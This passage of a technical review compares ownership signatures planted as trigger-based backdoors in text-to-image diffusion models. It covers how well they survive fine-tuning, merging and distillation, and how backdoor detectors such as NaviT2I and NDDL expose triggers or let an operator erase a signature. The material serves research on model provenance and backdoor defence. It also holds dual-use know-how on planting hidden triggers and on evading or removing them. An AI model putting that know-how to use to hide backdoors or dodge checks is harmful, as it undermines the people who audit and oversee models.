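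A reference model can also reduce random variation. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) subtracts the score that an independent language model gives each text, because some texts are harder for any model to predict. Similarly, some prompts make any image generator more likely to produce a black and white photo, and comparing models prompt by prompt would remove that effect.

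#### A difference is not yet a match

Qi and colleagues build a reference model into their test. Their Cert-LAS method has no trigger. It trains the owner's model so that a private classifier assigns its images to the wrong class, and it then compares the suspect with an unmarked reference. For each image j, D_j is the difference between the two models' scores, and the test statistic is

T = √N · D̄ / s_D

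Here N is the number of images, and D̄ and s_D are the average and standard deviation of the difference. A large T means the two models differ by more than random variation would explain.

But unrelated models can also differ from each other. The private classifier gave the marker result for 12.5% of the reference model's images and 31.2% of those from SDXL, which was unmarked. With 100 images from each model, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tests, so a simple comparison of the two rates would wrongly flag SDXL as marked. Qi and colleagues avoided this error because their threshold was 42.6%, well above the reference model's rate, and the marked model scored close to 100%.

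None of the 11 unmarked models checked reached the threshold. Z-Image, another image generator, scored 0.8%, and nine fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion v1.3 to v1.5 scored between 10.1% and 12.7%. This is a useful test of false positives across models, but even if the 11 models were independent, it would show with 95% confidence only that the false positive rate is below 24%. The nine Stable Diffusion versions are closely related, so they provide less evidence than nine independent models would. An owner would need to test about 300 independent models, with no false positives, to support a rate below 1% this way.

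### What would convince a judge?

A visible match is easier to explain than any of these statistics. Zhang, Das and colleagues note that plaintiffs in lawsuits over training data, such as *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, typically show that a model can reproduce part of their work. The researchers consider this sound evidence if the output is long and hard to guess and the prompt does not reveal it. A QR code that appears in response to "[V]" meets these conditions. If it contains a web address with ten random letters, there are 141 trillion possible addresses.

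A well-known logo is weaker evidence than an unpublished picture. Zhang, Das and colleagues point out that a model could be familiar with Harry Potter without having been trained on the books, because so many other pages discuss him. Similarly, an unrelated image generator may have learned a company's logo from public pictures and might produce it when a prompt includes the company's name. Huang and colleagues' proposal to link the word "[X]" to company X's logo has this weakness. An owner should therefore use a trigger unrelated to the company and a picture that has never been published.

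An accused image service will look for false positives. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes an investigator who uses a statistical test to show a judge or jury that a company trained a model on sensitive data. The company responds by running the same test on similar data that it did not use, and the test flags much of that data too. An image service could similarly run the owner's test on unrelated models, or try other strange strings on its own model. An owner who has already done both and recorded the results will have a stronger case.

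If the images leave doubt, a white-box check can provide further evidence. Ong and colleagues planted a second mark in the weights of the GAN layers that rescale the network's internal values. This mark converts to readable text, and they propose examining it if the logo alone is not convincing. The trusted authority that Qi and colleagues propose could obtain the suspect model through forensic procedures or a lawful request, without having to reveal the owner's secrets to the other side.

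Qi and colleagues write that "provable bounds on false positives are essential for evidential admissibility", but they cite no court ruling or technical standard on planted signatures to support this. The lawsuits that Zhang, Das and colleagues mention concern training data, so they do not settle how a court would treat a secret trigger.

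## Does the signature survive fine-tuning?

A signature can show where a model came from only if it is still there when the owner tests for it, and by then someone has often trained the model further. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, a single memorised picture usually disappears within 2,000 steps of further training. SleeperMark's hidden message lasted much longer, and at least 93% of triggered images still carried it in the main tests of two studies.

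### Why further training erases a signature

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights to reduce its loss on new pictures and captions. The captions almost never contain the trigger, so this loss does not depend on the signature, and the training does not restore the signature if it starts to fade.

The weights that turn the trigger into the signature logo also help the denoiser draw dogs, faces and skies, and fine-tuning changes them to suit the new task. Neural networks often lose old skills this way when they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

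A standard approximation shows what the damage depends on:

damage ≈ ½ · Σ h_i · d_i²

Here d_i is the distance fine-tuning moves weight i, and h_i is how sharply the signature's loss rises when that weight moves. The formula assumes the owner trained the signature in well, and it ignores interactions between weights. Because the distance is squared, small changes do little damage, but the damage grows quickly as the changes get larger. An owner can try to make the signature less sensitive to typical fine-tuning changes, or store it in weights that fine-tuning hardly moves.

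LoRA can damage the signature even though it leaves the original weights unchanged, because the adapted model uses the sum of those weights and the correction LoRA adds. If the user keeps the correction in a separate file, an examiner can leave it out and test the original weights, but only with white-box access.

### Tests on Stable Diffusion v1.4

Wang and colleagues compared SleeperMark with WatermarkDM, which plants one picture, and with AquaLoRA, which marks every image. They fine-tuned the marked models in three ways:

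- With LoRA, they taught the model the style of the Japanese comic *Naruto* from about 1,200 pictures.
- With DreamBooth, which changes all the denoiser's weights, they taught it a particular subject, such as one corgi. They repeated this for five subjects and averaged the results.
- With ControlNet, they added layers that let a user steer the image with an outline drawing, and trained on a large set of captioned photographs.

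After each run, they generated 5,000 images and measured the detection rate at one in a million:

| Further training | Steps | WatermarkDM | AquaLoRA | SleeperMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 88.3% | 98.0% | 99.9% |
| LoRA, rank 20 | 200 | 74.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| LoRA, rank 20 | 2,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.2% |
| LoRA, rank 640 | 200 | 13.8% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| LoRA, rank 640 | 2,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 98.0% |
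| DreamBooth | 200 | 88.9% | 3.2% | 99.9% |
| DreamBooth | 400 | 46.8% | 0.5% | 98.7% |
| DreamBooth | 1,000 | 21.0% | 0.3% | 93.4% |
| ControlNet | 200 | 69.1% | 0.0% | 98.3% |
| ControlNet | 1,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 98.1% |
| ControlNet | 20,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.5% |

A strict threshold does not fully explain the zeros for WatermarkDM. In a separate LoRA run at rank 10, the planted picture was unrecognisable to the eye after about 800 steps. A higher rank gives the correction more adjustable numbers, and after 200 steps WatermarkDM had lost far more at rank 640 than at rank 20.

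Step counts are not directly comparable across the three methods. The learning rate, which sets the size of each change, was 20 times higher for LoRA than for DreamBooth, and LoRA trains only a correction to the attention layers.

The ControlNet comparison was also uneven, because Wang and colleagues tested the other two methods with real outline drawings but WatermarkDM with a blank one. Once a model has learned to follow outlines, a blank drawing is an instruction to produce a picture without edges, which could suppress the planted picture even if fine-tuning has not erased it. This probably does not explain the whole loss, because WatermarkDM had already reached zero by step 1,000, while the model needed up to 10,000 steps to learn to follow the drawings.

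#### When the message does fade

DreamBooth was the hardest test for SleeperMark. DreamBooth normally includes a safeguard called prior preservation, which also trains the model on ordinary pictures of the same kind of subject, such as other dogs if the subject is a dog. When Wang and colleagues removed this safeguard, the hidden message faded much faster. But the model also lost its other abilities, and after 600 steps it only reproduced the few photographs it had trained on. They argue that such a model is no longer worth protecting.

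Wang and colleagues tried triggers of 2 to 14 characters and fine-tuned each model for 5,000 steps with LoRA at rank 640. Longer triggers kept the message more accurate but also changed ordinary images slightly more.

On DeepFloyd-IF, the pixel-based model, SleeperMark was the only one of the three methods whose signature survived LoRA training of either network. SleeperMark stores its message in the first upscaling network, so training the base network, which generates the small image, hardly affected it. The same training destroyed WatermarkDM's picture, which is stored in the base network.

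### The same comparison in 2026

Qi and colleagues repeated the comparison and added full fine-tuning, which can change every weight of the denoiser. They used four collections of pictures:

| New training data | WatermarkDM after 400 steps | WatermarkDM after 2,000 steps | SleeperMark after 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoons | 71.6% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Landscapes | 66.7% | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| Celebrity faces | 13.7% | 0.0% | 98.4% |
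| Artworks | 10.5% | 0.0% | 98.8% |

The choice of fine-tuning data barely affects the final results, but it does affect how quickly the signature is lost. An owner who tested WatermarkDM only on cartoons, and only for 400 steps, would greatly overestimate how well its signature survives.

The LoRA results also agree with the earlier ones. After 2,000 steps, WatermarkDM was at zero at every rank and SleeperMark was between 98.8% and 99.6%. Qi and colleagues also tried Custom Diffusion, another way to teach a model a particular subject. After 500 steps, WatermarkDM was at zero and SleeperMark at 99.1%.

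After 1,000 steps of DreamBooth fine-tuning, SleeperMark reached 98.8%, compared with 93.4% in the earlier test. Qi and colleagues used pictures of a dog, while the earlier figure is an average over five subjects, so the choice of subject may explain the difference. The two papers share two authors, so the second is a less independent check on the first.

WatermarkDM kept a detection rate of about 21% after 1,000 DreamBooth steps in both studies. That could be enough for an owner who can request several images. If each image independently has a 20.9% chance of passing, there is a 99% chance that at least one of 20 will pass. But Wang and colleagues' figure is an average over five subjects, and the signature picture could have survived almost intact for one and disappeared for the other four. In that case, requesting more images would not help for those four subjects.

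Planting SleeperMark took Qi and colleagues 13.7 hours on four graphics processors, compared with 3.2 hours for WatermarkDM. The extra ten hours are a minor drawback for an owner who expects users to fine-tune the model.

### Why did earlier tests look more hopeful?

Zhao and colleagues, who designed WatermarkDM, called it robust to DreamBooth. Training length could explain part of the disagreement, since Wang and colleagues found no loss after 200 DreamBooth steps. Unlike the original, their version also used another trigger and what appears to be a much weaker penalty on weight changes. Neither later study measured how these choices affect durability.

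Whether a signature appears to survive also depends on how it is measured. *“Lazy” Layers to Make Fine-Tuned Diffusion Models More Traceable* tested WatermarkDM after 6,000 steps of fine-tuning on photographs similar to those used to plant the mark. The test could still tell the marked model from an independent one 71.8% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. So fine-tuning can leave a trace that a threshold of one in a million misses, but a trace this weak would not support an accusation.

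#### A patch that lasted 10,000 steps

Zhai and colleagues reported a more durable signature. They trained a landscape patch into Stable Diffusion v1.4 for 4,000 steps and then fine-tuned the model on ordinary captioned pictures. After 10,000 steps, the mean squared error between the corner of the image and the stored patch was only 0.068. They did not include their style or subject signatures in this experiment.

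Several differences could explain why the patch outlasted WatermarkDM's picture:

- The new pictures came from the same collection that Zhai and colleagues had used to plant the patch. Such data probably gives the model less reason to change than a set of cartoons or faces does. The 2026 results confirm that the data affects the speed of the loss, but nobody in these studies fine-tuned the patch on unfamiliar data.
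- The error is an average over pixels and does not show how many images would pass a strict test. A patch could become blurred in every image, or vanish from a few, and give the same average.
- The model learned the patch with thousands of different captions, whereas WatermarkDM links one prompt to one picture. A habit that works with any caption may be harder to disturb. This is plausible, but a fair test would have to plant both signatures in the same model, fine-tune on the same data and use the same measure.

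The GAN logos of Ong and colleagues also survived further training well, with an SSIM of 0.96 afterwards. This is little evidence about text-to-image models, because a GAN generates an image in one pass and the trigger here is a set of extreme input values that ordinary training never produces.

#### When the new captions contain the trigger

The patch did not last if the trigger appeared in the new training data. When Zhai and colleagues put the trigger at the start of some captions, paired with normal pictures, the error quickly rose to the level of an unmarked model, because the model was now trained directly to ignore the trigger. The patch faded more slowly when the trigger appeared at random positions, since the model had learned to respond to it at the start.

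Someone who knows the trigger could use this to remove the signature, but a user could also do so by accident. Zhai and colleagues' standard trigger, the zero-width space, sometimes turns up in text copied from web pages. Their model with three signatures used "sks" for the black and white style, and Wang and colleagues used the same word to name the new subject in their DreamBooth tests. A user who taught the three-signature model "sks dog" from colour photographs would unknowingly train against the owner's signature. Owners should therefore avoid words that tutorials and training scripts commonly use to name new subjects.

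### Why does the hidden message last?

Wang and colleagues hypothesised that SleeperMark's fixed offset would outlast WatermarkDM's memorised picture because the offset does not depend on what an image shows. To look for evidence of this in the weights, they fine-tuned a whole marked model on ordinary photographs and compared the direction each weight moved with the direction it had moved when they planted the message. The changes that worked against the message were mainly in layers that had contributed little to planting it. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because the comparison covers only one fine-tuning run and does not show what caused the pattern.

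### Using layers that change little

*“Lazy” Layers* instead tries to store the signature in the layers whose weights change least during fine-tuning. The team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to draw dogs in response to the prompt "A Cat" and measured how much each layer's weights changed. Although the training could change every layer, only a few changed much. The paper calls these layers busy and the rest lazy.

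To find out how much the busy layers matter, the team swapped layers between a model that drew cats and a version of it fine-tuned to draw dogs. Copying only the 50 busiest layers, about 23% of the total, from the dog model into the cat model brought most of the improvement in drawing dogs, while copying the other 170 made little difference. The paper argues that fine-tuning breaks an ordinary backdoor because the backdoor runs from the prompt to the finished image and so passes through every busy layer.

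The owner doesn't know in advance which layers a future user's data will make busy. The method, called arbitrary-in-arbitrary-out (AIAO), therefore uses many short stretches of the network:

1. The program picks two layers at random, an entry layer i and a later exit layer j.
2. At the entry layer, it selects about 5% of the numbers in the network's internal picture and gives them a secret pattern of plus and minus signs. The sizes of the numbers stay the same.
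3. Training rewards the network if the selected numbers at the exit layer then show that layer's own secret pattern of signs.
4. If the program has not inserted the trigger, training rewards the opposite signs at the exit layer. The network therefore cannot succeed by always producing the secret pattern.

If C of the network's L layers are busy and could be anywhere, the expected number between the two chosen layers is

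C · (j − i) / L

When the program picks the entry layer uniformly at random from the whole network and the exit layer in the same way from the layers after it, the stretch between them covers a quarter of the layers on average. That stretch therefore includes, on average, a quarter as many busy layers as a backdoor that runs through the whole network.

The owner checks a model by repeating this with different pairs of layers while the model generates an image, then averaging the matches. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, 99.7% of responses were still correct after 6,000 steps of further training. The test distinguished the marked model from an independent one 91.1% of the time, compared with 71.8% for WatermarkDM. At least 99% of responses were also correct after fine-tuning on photographs followed by DreamBooth.

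The team also tested the white-box method of Peng and colleagues, which mixes a secret picture into every step of generation. After 500 steps of fine-tuning a cat model on dogs, fewer than one in a thousand responses were correct, and the trigger produced images that looked like noise.

#### How much do the lazy layers explain?

Avoiding busy layers explains only part of AIAO's success. In a version with one fixed pair of layers near the two ends of the network, the share of correct responses fell from 100% to 20.4% after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning. Choosing the layers at random raised this to 72.4%. Keeping the fixed pair but training for opposite signs without the trigger raised it to 84.9%, and combining random layers with opposite signs raised it to 99.9%. Teaching the network to distinguish triggered from ordinary input therefore helped more than the choice of layers. SleeperMark also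 trains on triggered and ordinary prompts side by side, while WatermarkDM trains only on the trigger.

It is also unclear whether the layers that change most are unpredictable. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 on six collections of pictures and found that much the same layers changed most each time, many of them in the second half of the U-Net. Values that carry information about the noise level were among those that changed least. The two studies may disagree because Qi and colleagues corrected for the number of weights in a layer. The earlier study did not, so large layers counted for more in it.

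If the pattern is as regular as Qi and colleagues found, an owner could identify the lazy layers, which change least during fine-tuning, before releasing the model. But SleeperMark trains the attention layers in the second half of the U-Net, including some that Qi and colleagues list among those that change most, and its message still survives fine-tuning. A layer can apparently change a lot without undoing a signature, as long as it changes in a direction that the signature does not depend on.

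AIAO requires the owner or an examiner to be able to read and alter the network's internal values, which is a practical disadvantage. The team also tried the idea in a black-box setting, planting the signature of Peng and colleagues in one randomly chosen layer at a time and changing the layer every 200 steps. This raised the rate of correct identification after fine-tuning from 67.9% to 76.6%, still far from what an owner would need to accuse someone.

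### Replacing the image decoder

People who use Stable Diffusion often replace the image decoder with one that gives sharper or more vivid pictures. Wang and colleagues retrained the decoder on ordinary photographs and also replaced it with three public alternatives. SleeperMark lost almost no accuracy, because its message is in the latent image before the decoder expands it. The owner can read the message with the original image encoder without knowing which decoder the service uses. Stable Signature, which puts its mark in the decoder, was highly vulnerable to the same changes.

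### Newer architectures

Almost all the durability results for triggered signatures come from U-Net models, mainly Stable Diffusion v1.4. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two newer models, SDXL and Sana-1.6B, but only to test their own Cert-LAS mark, which has no trigger. Sana is a transformer trained with flow matching, the approach FLUX.2 uses. After 2,000 steps of full fine-tuning on each of the four collections, the mark's detection rate was at least 98.8% on SDXL and 99.3% on Sana.

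This shows that a trained-in mark can survive fine-tuning in a flow-matching transformer, but it doesn't show that a QR code or a hidden message would. SleeperMark's training could probably be adapted, because it only needs an estimate of the finished latent image. In a common form of flow matching, the noisy image is z_t = (1 − t) · z_0 + t · ε and the network estimates the direction v = ε − z_0, so the estimate is

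ẑ_0 = z_t − t · v

Choosing which layers to train is a harder problem. Wang and colleagues trained only the second half of the U-Net to protect ordinary images, but many transformers keep the same resolution throughout, so they have no corresponding half. The owner of such a model would have to find suitable layers by experiment and then repeat the fine-tuning tests.

### Merged, compressed and distilled models

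Users also combine models without any training, by averaging their weights. Wang and colleagues and Qi and colleagues did not test this, but simple arithmetic suggests what to expect. Let θ_0 be the weights before the owner planted the signature, w the change that planted it, and u and v the changes that two users made by fine-tuning. If both users started from the marked model, an equal average of their models is

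½(θ_0 + w + u) + ½(θ_0 + w + v) = θ_0 + w + ½(u + v)

When the two users' models are averaged, the signature's change w remains in full, while each user's change is halved. The merge might even make the signature easier to detect than in either model alone. But if one of the users started from an unmarked version, only half of w remains. A network does not respond in proportion to its weights, so half of the change may produce a faint signature or none. This is a reason not to release an unmarked version of the same model. If an owner gave each licensee a different code, two licensees who merged their copies could dilute both codes in the same way.

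Compression also changes a model's weights, usually to make the model smaller or faster. Qi and colleagues tested a model marked with Cert-LAS by storing its weights at lower precision and, separately, by removing some of them. Moderate compression did not affect the check. Storing each weight in four bits weakened the check considerably, but also badly damaged the pictures.

Distillation is probably a greater threat to triggered signatures. It trains a new model, the student, to imitate an existing model's outputs, often so that it can generate an image in fewer steps. If the student starts with random weights and is trained only on images from ordinary prompts, it cannot learn the signature, because a good backdoor leaves those images almost unchanged. A mark on every image has a better chance of passing to the student, since every training image contains it. Zhao and colleagues put the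 string of bits into their small models in the same way, by training them on marked images.

Many student models start from a copy of the original model's weights. Distillation is then closer to fine-tuning, and the signature might survive. Using fewer steps could still degrade a hidden message. SleeperMark's accuracy dropped somewhat when Wang and colleagues generated images in 15 steps, and a student that generates an image in one to four steps may have too few to add a readable message.

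## Can an outsider find or remove the signature?

Software that protects users from malicious backdoors can also expose or disable an owner's signature, because the signature is itself a backdoor. A company that runs a model from an unknown source has good reason to install such software, since someone may have trained the model to draw violent or sexual pictures in response to a hidden phrase. The company cannot tell in advance whether a backdoor's maker meant harm.

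Some of these tools can block a backdoor without detecting it. *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that slightly rewording prompts blocked a wide range of published backdoors, in many cases cutting the activation rate from 100% to zero. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that this approach does not reliably show which prompts contained a trigger. A service that rewords prompts for safety could therefore block an owner's test without knowing that its model carries a signature.

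Other tools repair the model itself. *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents one for service providers who receive a warning from an outside auditor. It disabled an average of 98.5% of triggered samples across five backdoor attacks, with only a mild loss of image quality. The tests covered only attacks, so they do not show how well a signature designed to persist, such as SleeperMark's hidden message, would survive the repair.

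### What gives a trigger away

Many detectors check each prompt as a user submits it. *UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a firewall that rejects suspicious prompts and lets the rest through. An owner's test prompt might then return an error message instead of an image.

The most obvious clue is unusual wording. Strings such as "[V]" rarely appear in image descriptions, so a language model can flag them as out of place.

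An outsider can also detect a trigger by checking whether the images resemble one another too closely. UFID adds random phrases such as "Iron Man" to a prompt, generates a small batch of images and measures how similar they are. The images normally change with the phrases, but they stay nearly the same if the prompt contains a trigger that overrides the rest of it. The test needs only the prompts and images, so someone without the model's weights can run it.

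Triggers also leave traces inside the network. *T2IShield* (2024) compares the attention maps of the words in a prompt, which become unusually alike when the prompt contains a trigger. This check requires the model's weights, which the operator of a stolen copy has.

### NaviT2I

Zhai, Li and colleagues, in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, presented a faster detector, NaviT2I, at the ICCV computer vision conference in 2025. The lead author had also led the 2023 work on the corner patch and the style backdoors. NaviT2I measures how much each word in a prompt affects the activity of the network's neurons:

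1. The program replaces one word with a blank token. It repeats this for every word except very common ones such as "the".
2. For each version of the prompt, the model runs only the first denoising step. The program measures how much the neurons' outputs differ from those for the full prompt.
3. It divides this difference by the change in the encoded text, which gives a value V_k for word k. A word that changes the meaning a lot will naturally change the neurons' outputs too, and the division corrects for that.
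4. It compares the largest value with the average of the lower ones:

S = max(V) / mean(V′)

V′ leaves out the highest quarter of the values. The program flags the prompt if S is more than 1.2 standard deviations above its average for ordinary prompts.

The first step is enough because a prompt has the most influence at the start, when the image is still nearly pure noise. To check this, the team switched between a triggered and an ordinary prompt partway through generation. The final picture followed the earlier prompt, even when that prompt was used for fewer steps. Stopping after one step is also faster, taking 1.2 seconds for a typical test caption, compared with 33 seconds for UFID.

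The usual score for a detector is AUROC, the probability that it rates a random triggered prompt as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 50%. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, with equal numbers of triggered and ordinary prompts, NaviT2I's results included:

| Backdoor and trigger | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Corner patch, invisible character | 97.0% | 91.4% |
| Corner patch, "I like this photo." | 89.7% | 79.2% |
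| Change of style, look-alike letter | 99.8% | 91.8% |
| Object learned from a few photographs, "* car" | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| EvilEdit, a direct edit of the attention weights, "beautiful cat" | 85.5% | 71.7% |
| Average of all eight backdoors tested | 96.3% | 89.3% |

Several of these are backdoors an owner might use as a signature. UFID averaged 69.3% AUROC in the same test. It scored 99.9% on one backdoor that replaces the whole picture, but 47.6% on the patch with the invisible character, because most of a patched picture still follows the prompt.

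NaviT2I's threshold would cause many false alarms. If the scores of ordinary prompts follow a normal distribution, as the method assumes, 11.5% of them would exceed the threshold of 1.2 standard deviations above the average. Few commercial services would want to reject one prompt in nine. Triggered prompts are also very rare on a real service, so nearly every alarm would be false. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more triggers.

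An owner could use a less conspicuous trigger to avoid detection, but such triggers are harder to control. The trigger "I like this photo." was harder to detect than the invisible character, but 7% of ordinary prompts also set off its patch, compared with none for the character. Zhai and colleagues also tried the Bible's writing style as a trigger, but it worked for only 28.5% of prompts written in that style and misfired on 16.3% of ordinary ones.

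#### Newer detectors

Later tests found weaknesses in NaviT2I. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that its AUROC averaged 85.0% on five attacks against Stable Diffusion v1.4, and was only 54.9% on an attack triggered by sentence structure instead of a particular word. The paper's own detector, SET, strengthens and weakens the prompt's influence and measures how the network responds. Its AUROC averaged 95.1%, and was 92.9% on the sentence-structure attack. At the threshold SET selected automatically, however, it classified only 64.9% of the prompts in that attack correctly.

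Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, trained a detector, NDDL, only on ordinary prompts. NDDL learns how the latent image, the noise estimate and the attention maps normally change from one step to the next, and flags prompts that produce a different pattern. On five attacks against Stable Diffusion v1.5, its AUROC was between 97.0% and 99.2%, compared with 80.4% to 96.9% for NaviT2I. On Stable Diffusion v3.5, a transformer, NDDL scored 92.7% and NaviT2I 82.5% on the one attack tested.

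SleeperMark could be harder for NaviT2I to detect than these backdoors, because it adds its message mainly in the late steps and NaviT2I measures only the first step. NDDL follows the image through later steps and might do better. Both predictions are guesses, because neither detector's published tests included SleeperMark.

#### The first test can reveal the trigger

All these detectors need a prompt that already contains the trigger. Someone who has only the model's weights does not know the trigger, and Zhai and colleagues describe unknown triggers in text-to-image models as difficult to find because there are so many possible strings. The trigger is therefore fairly safe from discovery until the owner uses it.

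After that, a detector can identify the trigger as well as flag the prompt as suspicious. NDDL identified the exact trigger in 98.8% of prompts with a one-word trigger, and NaviT2I did so in 96.8%. When the trigger was a whole sentence, the rates were 89.2% and 81.5%. An operator who learns the trigger this way can block it or train the model to ignore it. An owner should therefore plan the first test as if it might be the only one, collect enough images to support a claim, and keep a second signature with a different trigger in reserve.

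### An audit of two ownership signatures

Qi and colleagues tested the signatures themselves, from the position of an operator who first examines the prompts and then the images. For the prompts, they used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. It calculates how unexpected each word i is after the words before it, m_i, and how unexpected the word is without any context, q_i. The score for the prompt is

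S_in = σ( max m_i / q_i )

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts the ratio to a number between 0 and 1. Because the formula uses the maximum, a single odd word is enough for a high score. Prompts with WatermarkDM's trigger scored 96.4%, and those with SleeperMark's scored 95.8%.

These scores can rank methods, but they are not the probability that a prompt contains a trigger. As printed, the formula cannot give a result below 50%, because neither m_i nor q_i can be negative, yet Qi and colleagues report 12.5% for their own method. They presumably rescaled the ratio. The scores don't show how many innocent prompts an operator would reject, and real customers also type misspellings, rare names and fragments of code.

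For the images, the program generates several pictures from a prompt with the trigger, p⁺, and from the same prompt without it, p⁻. It then calculates M, the average squared difference between pairs of pictures from the same prompt:

S_out = |M(p⁺) − M(p⁻)| / M(p⁻)

WatermarkDM's score of 93.3% means that two of its triggered images differ only about 7% as much as two ordinary ones. SleeperMark scored 2.5%, so an operator who found its prompts suspicious would not be able to confirm the suspicion from its images. This helps the owner only if the operator waits for confirmation, since a cautious operator could refuse a prompt because of its wording alone.

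### How small a change can harm the signature?

Someone who has the weights could also try to damage the signature by altering them. Qi and colleagues measured how large a change SleeperMark tolerates. When they moved the weights in a random direction, detection dropped noticeably only once the change reached 0.009. In the direction that harms detection most, a change of 0.0003 was enough.

SleeperMark's good record under fine-tuning is consistent with this, because fine-tuning for a new style or subject does not target the signature and so is unlikely to move the weights in the direction that would damage it most. The worst-case tests directly targeted the owner's check, for example the bits that SleeperMark's decoder reads, so they represent an adversary who knows the owner's secrets or can imitate them closely. Most thieves would know much less, but an owner can't be sure of that.

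### A signature without a secret prompt

Qi and colleagues' Cert-LAS method addresses both the conspicuous trigger and the vulnerable weights. The owner asks the model for "a photo of a cat" and gets normal-looking pictures of cats, but a private classifier classifies most of them as "dog". An operator cannot block such a prompt without also blocking ordinary customers.

The private classifier is another diffusion model. To classify an image x, the program adds noise to it, and the classifier estimates that noise twice, once with the caption "a photo of a cat" and once with "a photo of a dog". The average squared error with caption y is E(x, y), and the caption with the smaller error wins. A formula turns the errors into probabilities:

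p(y | x) = e^(−E(x, y)) / Σ e^(−E(x, y′)), summed over both captions y′

Training adjusts the owner's model until the classifier gives the model's cat pictures a probability of about 45% for "cat" and 55% for "dog". The small margin limits how much the pictures have to change. A larger margin hardly improved detection but moved the pictures further from the originals. Another part of the loss penalises visible differences from the pictures that the frozen copy generates.

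Cert-LAS raised the FID of Stable Diffusion v1.4 from 25.2 to 25.9, about the same as with SleeperMark. It took 2.2 hours to train on four graphics processors, compared with 13.7 for SleeperMark. Its image score in the audit was 1.6%, but both audit scores measure traces of a trigger, so a method without a trigger should do well.

#### Adding noise to the weights

The program adds random noise to the weights during training to protect the signature against changes to them. The model then has to learn a signature that works for a range of nearby weights, not just one exact set.

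The program sets each layer's noise in proportion to how far that layer's weights usually move during fine-tuning, as measured in a short trial run. Qi and colleagues keep the total noise equal to that of a uniform noise level of 0.01.

The verifier adds the same kind of noise again during the check. In one test, it made 100 noisy versions of the suspect model, used 100 verification images, and counted how often the classifier gave the marked result. If the share of marked results exceeds 42.6%, the verifier concludes that the suspect model derives from the owner's. The test took 2.2 hours, but using ten noisy versions worked equally well and took about 14 minutes.

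### What does the guarantee cover?

The noise makes it possible to prove that no small change to the weights can defeat the check. The noisy versions of the marked model form a cloud of points around its weights. If a thief changes the weights slightly, the cloud shifts, but most of it still overlaps with the old one. So if nearly all the models in the old cloud carry the signature, many in the new cloud must carry it too, whichever direction the weights moved.

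The size of the change, R, counts each layer's movement in units of that layer's noise:

R = √( Σ ‖δ_l‖² / σ_l² ), summed over all layers l

Here δ_l is the change to the weights of layer l, and σ_l is the noise level in that layer. If the lowest possible share of marked results is zero, and the check uses the same noise level as training, the guarantee holds whenever

Σ (s_j − s_(j−1)) · Φ( Φ⁻¹(P_j) − R ) > τ, summed over j from 1 to m

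The levels s_1 to s_m are shares of marked images between 0 and 100%, with s_0 = 0. P_j is a cautious estimate of how often a noisy version of the marked model reaches level s_j. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, and τ is the check's threshold. The sum is the lowest average share of marked results that the altered model can have.

For example, suppose 95% of the noisy versions reach every level up to 100%. Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.64, so after a change of R = 1.48, the formula gives Φ(0.16), or about 57%. This is above the 42.6% threshold, so the check would still succeed.

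R = 1.48 is also the largest change for which Qi and colleagues could guarantee success on Stable Diffusion v1.4 at the standard noise level. Spreading the same total noise evenly over the layers, instead of matching it to each layer, lowered the limit to 0.81. Training and checking with 20% more noise raised the limit to 1.68, but the check succeeded only 93.8% of the time on the unaltered marked model. With 40% more noise, the limit fell to 1.43 and the success rate to 84.7%.

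#### Tests beyond the guarantee

The paper's most striking robustness result comes from an experiment, not from the proof. Qi and colleagues attacked each signature directly while limiting the total change to the weights, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The detection rates at one in a million were:

| Method | Limit 0.2 | Limit 0.4 | Limit 0.6 | Limit 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
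| WatermarkDM | 78.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SleeperMark | 99.9% | 86.1% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| Cert-LAS, no noise in the check | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cert-LAS, noise in the check | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 96.5% |

The limit of 0.8 and R are in different units. If every layer had a noise level of 0.01, the guaranteed R of 1.48 would correspond to a total change of about 0.015. The strongest attack in the table was roughly 50 times larger. Cert-LAS withstood it in this test, but the proof does not rule out that a better attack of the same size could succeed.

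The guaranteed range is also small compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The denoiser of Stable Diffusion v1.4 has about 860 million weights. With Adam, the most common training algorithm, the first full-size step moves most weights by roughly the learning rate. At a rate of 0.00001, the total change is about 0.3, so by this estimate a single step exceeds the guaranteed amount some 20 times over. Cert-LAS still had a detection rate of at least 99.1% after 2,000 steps of full fine-tuning, but this is again an experimental result.

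The proof and the table also refer to different tests. The 96.5% detection rate is the share of images that pass a strict test of the classifier's confidence, with a false positive rate of one in a million. The guarantee applies to a test that counts cat and dog decisions at a 5% significance level, which allows one false match in 20 tests. After an attack with a limit of 0.8, this second test succeeded only about 67% of the time. An owner could demand a stricter level, but that would raise the threshold and shrink the guaranteed range.

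#### The price of Cert-LAS

The verifier needs the suspect model's weights to add noise to it, and obtaining them could take a legal dispute. Until then, the owner can only request cat pictures and run the classifier on them. After ordinary fine-tuning, this simpler check had a detection rate of at least 98.7% in the main tests, but it has no guarantee. It failed against a direct attack at the smallest limit in the table, where SleeperMark was almost unaffected. For an owner with only black-box access, Cert-LAS is harder to notice than SleeperMark but may be easier to remove.

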